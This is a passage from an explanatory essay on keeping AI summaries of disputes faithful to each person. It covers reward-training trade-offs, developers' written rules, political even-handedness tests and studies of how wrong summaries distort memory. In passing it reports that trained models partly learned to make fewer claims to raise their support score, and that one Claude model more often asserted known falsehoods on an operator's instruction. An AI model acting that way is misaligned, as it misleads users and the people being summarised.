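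The support-only gains overstate how much more accurate the model became. It learned partly to be accurate and partly to make fewer claims, and an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to include an unsupported one. If every claim had a 90% chance of being supported, cutting an answer from 16 claims to 11.7 would raise the share of fully supported answers from about 19% to 29%, roughly half of the improvement in the table. Wang and colleagues also report that the support rate of individual claims changed much less during training than the other measures.

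The absolute figures are less alarming for summarizers than they seem, because one of the four tests made the models answer from memory, whereas a summarizer always has the thread to work from. Hardly any answers in that test were fully supported, which lowers the average.

Other training studies ran into the same trade-off. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), answers tended to get shorter when training penalized unsupported claims, and each of the three remedies the researchers tried had a drawback. Blandness is a related problem. When Wang's team had an AI judge compare creative writing by Qwen3-4B with a fixed rival's, Qwen3-4B won 21% of the time before support-only training and 11% after it. Creative writing is very different from summarizing a quarrel, but a model that avoids risk could well summarize the dispute about the street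 as "Residents expressed a range of views."

Rewarding completeness can make summaries too long. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summarizer for AI agents' memory by rewarding it when another model can use its summary to reconstruct hidden parts of the original text. The paper notes that this reward alone may favour overlong summaries, so it subtracts a penalty for length. If the developer sets the penalty too high, the model will presumably drop qualifications like Ben's to save words.

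Wang's support score treats one error the same as ten, so it isn't a true claim-by-claim reward. *GRACE* (2026) comes closer by scoring each step of a model's reasoning for faithfulness to a supplied text. When training rewarded only the final answer, a very small version of Qwen3 gave better answers, but its faithfulness fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding the step-by-step score improved both its answers and its faithfulness.

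The largest improvement comes from *KuaFu* (2026), a system that answers questions about long records of what users did. Its training penalized invented facts, omissions, wrong timing and broken reasoning, and rewarded completeness. On 1,000 questions, the share of answers with invented facts fell from 33.5% to 4.5% while completeness stayed at about 91.5%, so a system can become more accurate without leaving more out. Unlike heated disputes, though, logs of user activity contain no sarcasm and no entries that contradict each other. None of these studies trained a model on disputes, and using each person's line in the list as a required point is still only a proposal.

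### Developers' rules and tests of even-handedness

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec has faithfulness to human intent as its foundation, and its other values include honesty and transparency. In its constitution, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to be able to argue for a view in terms that people who hold it would recognize.

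These aims are sensible, but they are mostly about the people using the model. Ben may never have used it, and somebody else asked for the summary. Faithfulness to that person's intent doesn't protect Ben if they want a one-sided account. He has to rely on the rules on honesty, which models don't always follow. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows an operator's instructions to assert things it knows are false.

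Anthropic tests models for political bias using what it calls "paired prompts", two requests on the same topic from opposite sides. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then for an argument that the law weakens healthcare. An AI grader decides whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged. The test has 1,350 pairs, according to *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness*.

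Fortune (2025) reported these scores in November 2025:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

All of these models now have successors, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. Anthropic also designed the test and used Claude as the grader. To check Claude's grading, it had GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but never did what the user had asked. A summary could wrongly pass as even-handed in the same way if it described one side's view in detail and merely acknowledged that the other side has concerns.

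A summary could get a perfect score and still misrepresent a named person. Suppose 50 residents support a plan and 50 oppose it. A summarizer that exaggerates the views of ten people on each side treats the sides identically but misreports 20 people.

Equal treatment can also hurt one person more than others. A summarizer that dropped everyone's conditions would treat the whole street the same way, but only Ben stated a condition. Swapping his name with Amara's wouldn't reveal the problem, since Amara would then be misreported in the same way. The swap in step 6 detects bias, but only the comparison in step 4 can detect errors that the summarizer makes regardless of who is speaking.

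### Would the people who hold a view accept the account?

The ideological Turing test comes closer to measuring accuracy. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011, borrowing from Alan Turing's idea of a machine that passes for human. A person tries to explain a view they reject so well that judges can't tell them from a real believer. The version applied to AI is usually simpler, and the criterion is whether people who hold a view would agree with the model's description of it. According to Fortune, Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude include being able to pass this test when a user asks for opposing views.

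To pass, a model would have to avoid many straw men. For example, one that explained opposition to street closures as selfishness would fail, because opponents don't describe themselves that way.

But the test is about a type of person. In Caplan's version, the way to win is to sound like a typical believer, and the same habit misrepresents someone whose view is untypical. Drivers might accept "Drivers worry that a closure will make it harder to reach the shops" as an account of what drivers think, but a summary would still be wrong to attribute that worry to Ben, whose message was about buses.

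The obvious fix is to ask the person who wrote the message. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether talking to an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories, did something similar. Participants described a belief in their own words, and a model condensed it to one sentence. The researchers instructed the model to write a description that "the person who wrote the statement would concur with", without judging the belief or calling it a conspiracy theory. Participants then read the sentence and reported how strongly they believed it.

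That is a good model for step 7, because asking "How far do you believe this?" can reveal that a summary overstates someone's view, whereas "Is this fair?" may just get a polite yes. The prompt's instruction to frame the belief as an assertion would need changing, because it suits a firm believer but could turn Dev's indecision into a position.

### Correcting a line from memory

The last step assumes that people remember what they said. A September 2026 experiment suggests that reading a wrong summary can interfere with their memory. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a short animated film in which a red car approaches a junction and hits a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. A day or two later, participants read a summary of the film and answered 12 two-option questions.

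SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports results for the 328 people analyzed. The sign was correctly identified by 83.6% of those whose summary matched the film, but by only 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign, slightly worse than guessing. Participants still remembered the film in general, since 96.6% recalled whether it took place by day or at night.

Telling people that an AI had written the summary did not protect their memories from distortion, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Neither did distrust of AI or familiarity with it.

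These numbers may not apply directly to disputes, for several reasons. Participants were recalling a detail of someone else's accident, while Ben would be recalling his own opinion, which he presumably still holds. The large effect also comes from a single question. The researchers deliberately put the wrong sign in the summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how often an AI's own mistakes would mislead people. And because participants chose between only two options, we can't tell whether the summary replaced a memory or just supplied an answer to people who had never noticed the sign.

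*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment in which misleading AI summaries didn't significantly increase false memories, but misleading conversations with a chatbot did.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, studied something closer to a dispute. Their 432 participants read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report about it. Errors in the report distorted both their memory and their perceptions of the incident. Two safeguards helped partially, according to the researchers' conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). One was having people actively review the report.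 This modestly supports step 7, since people have to review a line to correct it.

The danger is probably greatest when people correct lines about somebody else. Ben knows whether he opposes the closure, but Chloe only heard what he said, and a summary that calls him an opponent may convince her that she remembers him saying so. Each person should therefore correct only their own line. The software should also limit its edits. A study by He and colleagues found that a strong model sometimes changed the wrong passage of the transcript even when the correction was right, so they told it to alter only the words that the correction was about.

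In an online thread, most of the memory problem goes away if the software shows Ben's original messages beside the summary's line about him. A spoken argument with a poor transcript is harder, because memory may be the only other record. The organizer could ask everyone to write their position in one sentence before they see the summary. Nobody seems to have tested this with people in a dispute, but it would take each person about a minute.
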